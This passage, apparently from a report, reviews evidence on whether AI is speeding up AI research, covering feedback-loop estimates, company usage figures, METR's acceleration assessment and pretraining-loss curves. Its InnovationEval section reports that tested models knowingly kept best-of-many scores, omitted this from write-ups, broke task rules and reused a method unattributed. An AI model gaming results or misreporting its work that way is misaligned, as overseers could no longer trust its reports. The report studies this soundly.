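The acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1, which requires each extra index point to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. The best models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, below the 15 percent threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is probably too high. They also think the gain per point is rising, which would put its current value above this average.

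The 15 percent threshold depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows sixfold a year and research inputs still grow threefold, the returns to research are 1.6 and the threshold falls to a little over 9 percent. That is almost the same as the estimated gain, so the calculation is only weak evidence that the loop cannot sustain itself.

In November, METR assessed that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, and guessed that AI was the main cause. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asked what this implied for each link in the loop:

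| Link | Davidson's revised view |
|---|---|
| More capable AI → more research labor | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More research labor → more total research effort | Slightly stronger |
| More total research effort → more capable AI | A bit stronger |

The first link changed most because research labor had increased a lot while the capability index had risen by only about two years' worth of progress. The third changed because some of the recent speed-up seems to have come from AI progress becoming easier, not from more effort. Davidson notes that anyone who doubts AI caused the speed-up should raise their estimate of the third link further. If AI didn't cause it, easier progress would have to explain it, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew much faster.

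The dispute over computing power is about the second link, on which the new evidence is least informative. Progress sped up even though training computing power did not grow any faster, which counts against the view that extra labor barely helps without extra chips. But a twofold gain is too small to test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that chips will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. In an earlier version of the post, from six days before, Davidson had written that the evidence ruled out strong bottleneck views. The later, more careful wording fits the evidence better because METR's judgment about the cause was partly a guess.

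Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but is far from inevitable. He also expects full automation to make AI progress much faster even if the loop is too weak to keep accelerating.

### What experts agree and disagree about

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research, with participants from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants agreed AI companies were already using their best models to build better ones, often before releasing them. Most expected this to increase. Participants also broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments and companies should prepare for one now, although estimates of its likelihood varied widely.

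They did not agree on whether progress would accelerate or level off. Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation works, and they describe four:

- **Explosion:** AI takes over a growing share of the work, and the faster progress soon removes the remaining bottlenecks.
- **Fizzle:** AI takes over a growing share of the work, but the returns to research are too low to sustain the acceleration.
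- **Amdahl's law:** Some tasks resist automation, so they limit the speed of the whole and people stay closely involved.
- **Expanding pie:** Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so it may be fast, but people remain central.

On the feedback condition, the first two differ over whether r is above 1, and in the third, AI is unlikely ever to do all the work. In the fourth, the list of tasks keeps growing, which none of the calculations above allows for.

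New evidence may not settle the dispute, because each side can explain away results that seem to favor the other. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those who expected slow progress saw a sign of limited general ability, while those who expected fast progress blamed the software connecting the model to the computer, which they thought developers could soon fix. When AI automates more research tasks, those who expect slow progress can reply that the easy tasks were bound to be automated first.

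Participants also disagreed about what fully automated AI research would mean for other kinds of work. Some thought it self-evident that an AI able to do this research could succeed at many of them. Others expected it to need new data for each field, or long periods of trial and error in the physical world. If the second group is right, the main effects elsewhere would come some time after AI companies were automated, which could give governments time to respond. Otherwise, the acceleration could take place in secret inside a few companies, with little visible effect until the resulting systems went into use.

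## Measuring how much AI research is done by AI

How much AI speeds up its own progress depends partly on how much of the research it already does. Outsiders long had to guess this from benchmark scores and the computing power that companies used. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published internal figures showing that AI was very quickly taking over much of the work. But when independent researchers gave AI agents whole research projects to do alone that year, the agents mostly failed.

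### Dividing the work into stages

Even if AI writes most of a company's code, people may still choose every project and judge every result. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore divides AI research into six stages and more than sixty tasks. Its model is O\*NET, a database of American jobs that economists use to track automation, whose own entry for computer researchers is too vague to help. The right-hand column here is an invented example, a project to reduce a model's arithmetic errors:

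| Stage | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choose arithmetic over the model's other weaknesses |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Propose training on worked solutions |
| Build | Code and data sets | Write the training code and collect the solutions |
| Run | Training runs, tests, hardware, serving models to users | Start the training run and restart it after a crash |
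| Analyze | Results of experiments, behavior of models | Work out whether the improvement is real |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, decisions | Persuade the team that trains the main model to adopt the change |

Epoch also rates how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). At level 3, "collaborates," AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. At level 4, "leads," it does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves.

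Anthropic applied this scale to itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic compiled about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into several hundred types. Its model Claude investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. In August, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February.

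The 26 percent figure depends on Anthropic's choice to count only work rated level 4 or above. Counting from level 3 would give more than 90 percent, and counting only level 5 would give zero. A task also goes from not counting to counting in full when its rating moves from 3 to 4, so a modest improvement across many tasks can look as if AI has suddenly taken over much of the work.

The index weights tasks by human working time, as The Rundown AI notes in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This is better than counting every task equally, but the result depends on whether the hours are measured before or after AI takes over the work. A job that once took 40 hours and now takes two hours of supervision gets 20 times as much weight under the old hours as under the new ones.

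Epoch acknowledges that its ratings are subjective and that the list describes research as people do it. AI systems might not need to do some of the tasks, such as writing each other memos.

### Usage and output

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 of them is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. The Rundown AI reported that by October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day.

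Running time measures effort, so an hour the agent spends repeating a mistake counts the same as an hour it spends fixing a bug. OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times the research, as eWeek points out in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

Spending has the same weakness. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents was worth more than $600 in mid-August and $2,400 by October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). These amounts are based on the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, so they rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if they give it no more work.

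Use also varies widely between people. At the 90th percentile, daily use in October was worth $23,000, almost ten times the median. Fortune (2026) observed in September that a few users seemed comfortable running many agents while most used them more hesitantly. That may be changing, since more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four simultaneous agents in the November figures.

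OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch's stages and found that output grew in every stage between January and August. Code was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs increased notably after that. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. The amount of text is a poor measure of importance, though, because a one-sentence decision can matter more than thousands of lines of code.

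Some of the best evidence that researchers are using AI in their work is that they ask each other for help less often. Posts in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels declined in 2026, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. One team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power by then, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

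Anthropic's best-known figures are about code. Its report *When AI builds itself* says that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Claude's true share of the code is probably well above 80 percent. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80 percent of it, the remaining 20 percent is still 1.6 times the engineer's entire 2024 output. People are probably not typing more than they did then, and one Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months. The remainder probably isn't all human work, because Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote and the remainder includes files that other software generates automatically.

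AI can write a large share of the code without raising productivity by as much. By Amdahl's law, if writing code took 40 percent of an engineer's time, an AI that wrote all of it instantly would make the engineer only about 1.7 times as productive. AI also makes it easy to produce code that nobody would have bothered to write before. For that reason, an October 2025 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that AI could write 90 percent of a company's code while making its engineers less than twice as productive.

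Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. As an example of work that AI made worth doing, it reports that in April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes are valuable, but Anthropic would probably never have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, so counting them as four years saved would exaggerate the benefit. A reader of Redwood Research's blog similarly objected to the idea of a "fraction of work done by AIs" because having AI changes what work a company does.

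### What staff estimate

A survey can deal with this problem by asking people to compare their output on the same work with and without AI. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with its model Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much.

Cunningham and colleagues used this fourfold gain in their estimate of the feedback loop, but thought it was probably too high. Anthropic agrees, noting that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and that METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Respondents also can't observe how long a project would have taken without AI, so each answer depends partly on a guess.

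Asking people what they would give up to keep their agents produces a lower figure. When OpenAI surveyed 101 of its staff with a hypothetical question of this kind, the median respondent would trade 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If a team of ten would shrink to six to keep its agents, then six people with agents are worth about as much to it as ten without, so each is about 1.7 times as productive.

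That calculation is rough, because when a team loses four colleagues, each person who stays has more computing power. In the same survey, respondents would have given up 30 percent of their computing power instead. But OpenAI's staff answered later in the year, when agents were stronger, and their answers still imply less than half the gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Forecasts that assume AI makes researchers four times as productive should also be run with a figure below two.

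Productivity per person also doesn't measure how fast the company as a whole works. Anthropic found that as engineers merged more code, human code review became a new bottleneck.

### Success on single tasks

OpenAI uses an AI agent as a classifier to check whether other agents finish their work. The classifier examines records of their sessions, estimates how long a person would have needed for each task, and looks for evidence of how the task turned out. In the September analysis, OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If uncertain outcomes tend to be poor ones, this made the agents look better than they were.

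OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, compared March with October using an updated method:

| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March | Finished without help, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4–8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

These success rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they depend partly on that choice. Suppose that two-to-four-hour tasks come in two types, and that agents complete 60 percent of one type and 10 percent of the other. If researchers learned to delegate more of the first type, raising its share of delegated tasks from 26 to 72 percent, the success rate would rise from 23 to 46 percent without any improvement in the agents. The rates can also understate improvement, because people who trust their agents more may give them harder work. OpenAI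 itself warned about such changes in what researchers delegate.

Better delegation is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because agents have also improved on tests where researchers don't pick the tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported this improvement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on METR's evaluations of public models, but added that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. Anthropic tests each new model on the same task, speeding up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 its best model made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure.

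Doubling an AI agent's success rate can much more than double the time saved. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends half an hour checking the result, and has to redo the whole task if the agent failed. At a success rate of 23 percent, this takes 2.8 hours on average and saves only 6 percent of the time. At 46 percent, it takes 2.1 hours and saves 29 percent. Checking time is as important as the success rate, but OpenAI's figures don't include it.

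A single automation percentage is also misleading because success rates vary widely between kinds of work, even within engineering. EconoTimes reported that, between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time when writing code that runs models for users.

In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern," which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had still needed at least one human intervention.

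Anthropic reports a much higher success rate than OpenAI, but the two rates can't be used to compare the companies' agents, because Anthropic sorted tasks by how open-ended they were and OpenAI by how long they would take. On the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the cause in about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. Claude also judged whether the tasks succeeded, and it may miss the same errors when grading that it missed when doing the work.

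### Choosing the next step

Most of these tasks fall in the build and run stages. Anthropic also tried to measure judgment. It reviewed real sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, and found 129 moments where the researcher took an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. It judged the model's step better in 51 percent of comparisons for the best model of November 2025 and in 64 percent for Mythos Preview.

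Anthropic picked moments when the human choice had turned out badly, so a win rate above half doesn't mean that the models have better judgment than the researchers. As a check, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20 percent of those cases.

If researchers make a weak move at a share *w* of their decisions, the two results together give the model an overall win rate of 64*w* + 20(1 − *w*) percent. This rate exceeds 50 percent, making the model the better guide overall, only if researchers make weak moves at more than about 68 percent of their decisions. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is still a useful comparison between models, because each was tested on the same moments.

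Suggesting a plausible next step can also be easier than carrying it out. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which reviewers rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, that advantage disappeared and reviewers preferred the finished human projects. The experiment used models from 2024 and 2025.

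### Whole projects

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported early results from InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test of all the stages together, in which an agent must invent a training method. The method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO was published too recently for the tested models to have seen it. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

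On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method. But it slowed training. After adjusting for that and excluding gains from breaking the rules of the task, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look good. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average by luck. The models' reasoning records show that both recognized this problem and kept the best scores anyway. Sol didn't mention the repeated runs in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Somebody therefore has to check every result, and a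 measure that relies on agents' own reports will be too high.

Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, still failed to match it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5 fell short even when Owen and Bye gave it the paper, so a lack of ideas was not the models' only difficulty.

InnovationEval is a hard test because it compares AI with a successful project. SDPO is a method that worked well enough to publish, and other researchers may have spent as much computing power on ideas that failed. The test therefore doesn't show how AI compares with an average researcher. It also covers only one problem so far. Agents far outperformed two human researchers on another research problem with a clear score, in an Anthropic experiment in automating alignment research.

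Much research has no such score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) designed a test for it, called a shadow evaluation, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the result as if reviewing for a leading conference. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the question.

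They used two papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resemble its training data. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, $3,000 for its running costs, and additional computing power for experiments.

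The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the agents' records:

- **Poor judgment of the standard required.** The agents drew broad conclusions from small, artificial or hand-picked data sets.
- **Uncreative responses to criticism.** An AI reviewer never once recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same flaws that the human experts later did. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
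- **Failure to abandon a dead end.** Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never started again with a fundamentally different approach.
- **Poor use of time and money.** One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.
- **Drift from instructions.** Both papers ran over the page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

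The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the software that connected the model to its tools. Of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

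Unlike InnovationEval, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them, possibly because these agents had to satisfy a reviewer, while InnovationEval gave its agents a number to increase.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work, and they had their own approaches to the same questions. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement is imminent. A second test of the tables question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced most of the same failures, so one badly configured agent doesn't explain them. Unlike the first agent, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days.

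Kirgis and colleagues also found that the agents' AI reviewer was too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the human experts rejected outright. It also listed the most serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. The reviewer's leniency is a reason to be wary of figures based on an AI model's judgments, such as Anthropic's 76 percent success rate.

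### Why agents can do the parts and fail at the whole

| Measure | Reading in 2026 | Source | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | OpenAI | Treating hours as results |
| Spending | $2,400 a day for the median researcher | EconoTimes | Overlooking a switch to more expensive models |
| Share of code | Over 80 percent | Anthropic | Treating it as a share of research |
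| Code per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level | Anthropic | Counting low-value code as progress |
| Staff estimates | 4 times the output | Anthropic | Trusting guesses about work without AI |
| Work that AI leads | 26 percent | IT之家 | Reading "leads" as "does alone" |
| Unaided success on 2–4-hour tasks | 46 percent | EconoTimes | Forgetting that researchers choose the tasks |
| Better next step than the researcher's | 64 percent after weak human moves, about 20 percent after strong ones | Anthropic | Quoting only the first figure |
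| Inventing a training method | 15 percent of the human method's gain | Owen and Bye | Generalizing from one problem |
| Writing a research paper | 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6 | Kirgis and colleagues | Generalizing from two papers |

The high readings and the failures are compatible because a project is a series of steps. If it has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it gets all ten right only 35 percent of the time, assuming the steps are independent and nobody corrects its errors. Inside a company, a researcher chooses the task, checks and corrects the result, and decides what to do next, so a failure may waste an afternoon instead of ruining the whole project.

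Agents also detect some errors much more easily than others. When four rented machines kept crashing during one shadow evaluation, the agent traced the crashes to a missing directory. A badly chosen data set causes no crash to alert the agent, so the experiments run, the results look orderly, and every later step builds on the mistake. Longer projects leave more room for such mistakes, which may be why agents in tests from 2024 and 2025 did better than human experts on AI research tasks when time was short and worse when it was long.

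How much this weakness limits AI progress is disputed. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. On that view, agents could speed up AI development a great deal without completing an original project alone. Kirgis and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended research. If little of it does, their results matter less for the pace of progress.

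Agents could also go suddenly from failing at whole projects to completing them. If the agent in the ten-step example improved from 90 to 99 percent on each step, its chance of completing the project would rise from 35 to 90 percent. The models that failed InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations already have stronger successors, and there are early signs of change in the stages where they were weakest. In interviews for OpenAI's November report, researchers still complained about the agents' judgment and "AI slop," and they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining.

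## Measuring whether AI capabilities are growing faster

If AI now does much of the work of AI research, new models should be improving faster than they used to. Researchers can test this in four steps:

1. Choose a measure of capability.
2. Choose an earlier period as the baseline.
3. Divide the present speed of improvement by the baseline speed. The result is the acceleration factor. A factor of 2 means that a year now brings as much progress as two years did then.
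4. Divide the acceleration among its possible causes.

The fourth step is the hardest, because several things usually change at a company at the same time.

### Choosing a measure

Whether AI progress appears to have accelerated over a given period can depend on the measure used. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time, began to grow 40 percent faster in October 2024. But Epoch AI found no acceleration in an index built from WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers may not have concentrated their training on work under those conditions. If so, part of the acceleration on the other measures reflects what developers chose to train models to do.

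The time horizon also has an uneven scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated it for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models that improved at a constant pace would move quickly from 3 minutes to 30 and then seem to slow down.

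Some other errors barely affect the speed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If all the horizons are 2.3 times too long, a measured rise from four hours to eight is really one from 1.7 hours to 3.5, which is still one doubling. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

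In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measure with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding. Most acceleration factors come from tasks with clear answers, so they describe progress on those tasks.

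### Choosing a baseline

Suppose a hypothetical company's models gained 10 index points a year until 2024, then 15 a year until late 2025, and have gained 30 a year since. The acceleration factor is 2 when the current rate is compared with the second period and 3 when it is compared with the first, and both figures are correct.

The best baseline for judging whether AI is speeding up research now is a period when AI gave researchers little help but their other methods were much the same as today's. A comparison with an earlier period would include the 2024 acceleration, which Epoch AI links to the arrival of reasoning models. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem in text before answering. That advance made models better, but AI did little of the research behind it. An unusually slow baseline would also mislead, by making ordinary progress afterward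 look like a breakthrough.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed estimate for a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, with effort equal to about 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models.

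METR measured capability with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as during the baseline, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Across other methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had become about twice as fast, but it would not be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

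The factor fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, in which case 1.9 is too high because part of the rise only corrects for those low scores. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the 1.4 less informative. Both figures matter because the difference between them is more than half of the apparent acceleration.

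Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the unreleased models in METR's data continue along the steeper line, which rules out a single jump by Anthropic with Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old rate. With only the public models, one could argue for that reading.

A one-off jump combined with a smaller change in speed remains possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's graph and found that this combination also fits well, with the later slope 1.63 to 1.69 times the earlier one. dprkay puts the recent trend at up to 29 points a year, which implies about 15 in the baseline period. At 1.63 times the baseline speed, models would gain about 24 points in a year, and a jump of five would make up the rest. The past year's total is the same with or without a jump, but if there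 was one, the forecast for the next year drops from 29 points to 24.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. The percentage applies to the extra speed, not the whole speed. With a factor of 1.9, the extra speed is 0.9 and AI's part of it is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the speed to about 1.7 times the baseline. The result changes a good deal with the inputs:

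| Total acceleration factor | Factor from AI alone if its share is 50 percent | If its share is 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.7 |
| 2.9 | 1.95 | 2.5 |

The public part of the argument works by elimination. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so compute growth can't explain the acceleration. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a larger part in late 2025, so the 80 percent applies to the present, not the whole year.

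Causes other than AI remain possible. dprkay notes that, of the eleven researchers METR quoted, one named hiring as the biggest factor and another named it as one of the two biggest. A third favored a factor other than AI, which Anthropic redacted.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Outsiders can fit their own lines to the index scores, as dprkay did, but they can't check why METR credits AI with most of the acceleration. They also can't check METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, because Anthropic redacted that analysis as well.

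The assessment is still much better evidence than a company's own announcement. METR saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute and unreleased models, and it disclosed how much its conclusions depended on redacted material. But it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Even full publication might not settle the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

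### What a doubling implies about researchers

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' productivity by far more than two. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

Her reasoning has three steps. First, capability grows through both more training compute and better methods. Suppose each contributed half of the old growth. If total growth doubles from 1 to 2 and compute still contributes 0.5, better methods must contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. If methods instead contributed two-thirds of the old growth, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

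Second, if labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, and the elasticity of substitution between them is one, the pace of research rises with the square root of labor. Making methods improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labor. Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing to maintain the new speed. Cotra roughly estimates that a tenfold boost is needed today.

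Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times, which she says fits surprisingly well. It does fit, but such self-reports are unreliable, and the trade-off OpenAI's staff were willing to make implied a boost of less than two times.

The elasticity is an even bigger assumption. At 0.5, the typical value across scientific fields, unlimited labor could only double the pace of software progress if computing power stayed fixed, so AI labor could not have made methods improve 2.5 or 3 times as fast. Either a shortage of computing power holds back AI research less than it does other fields, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

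### Pretraining loss

A second measure, from a different company, shows a much sharper break. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). All the models were tested on the same held-out data from OpenAI's own code.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) fits two straight lines to data on 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give an acceleration of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

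If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability its models assigned to the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year before the break and about 17 percent a year after it. This is a large change, but the models did not necessarily become more useful seven times as fast.

The slow baseline also inflates the factor. If loss had fallen by 0.05 a year before 2026 instead of 0.022, the same recent progress would give a factor of about three. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that the early years may have been so slow because OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described the model code-named Spud as two years of research bearing fruit at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the break in the curve.

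To see how strong this effect could be, suppose researchers find improvements each year that would lower loss by 0.05, but for two years none of them reaches a finished model. In the third year, all three years' improvements arrive together and loss falls by 0.15. The curve bends sharply even though research never sped up. gw treats a backlog like this as the default explanation, without insisting that it is what happened. If it is right, the loss of OpenAI's models should fall more slowly once the company has used up the backlog.

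In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in response, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

The levels of the two curves are not comparable. The companies used different test data, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word. Suppose two models each give the correct word a probability of one quarter. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss is 2 bits per token. If the second splits the word into two tokens, each with a probability of one half, its loss is only 1 bit per token, even though it predicts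 the word no better.

### Why loss and capability scores disagree

Neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows the break in early 2026 that one would expect if OpenAI's base models had suddenly begun to improve much faster. Three METR researchers suggested an explanation in a December 5 note, Techkoll reports. Models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as a long chain of reasoning before an answer. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss, and the balance between that progress and improvement in the base models has varied over OpenAI's history.

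With invented numbers, the explanation works like this:

| Year | Index points from better base models | Index points from better use of output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 2026 | 12 | 3 | 15 |

Loss tracks only the first column, so it would show a fourfold acceleration while the index showed none. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports. Kaplan made a compatible point the day before, that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly improved Anthropic's models on measures such as the Epoch index but hardly changed their loss.

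The two companies' data support each other less than the headlines suggested. Anthropic's capability scores show a clear acceleration from October 2025, with a fainter one in its loss. OpenAI's loss shows a sharp acceleration from February 2026, but its capability scores show none. Both patterns could have a common cause, such as AI agents taking over research work, or they could come from two unrelated events.

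### Reinforcement learning at different dates

In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment, a pseudonymous writer argues that the accelerations came from unrelated events. The Epoch index for the industry's best models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI, which had just introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no change then. Their rate of increase doubled in late 2025, and the pattern looks similar, with a sudden break and a roughly straight line on either side.

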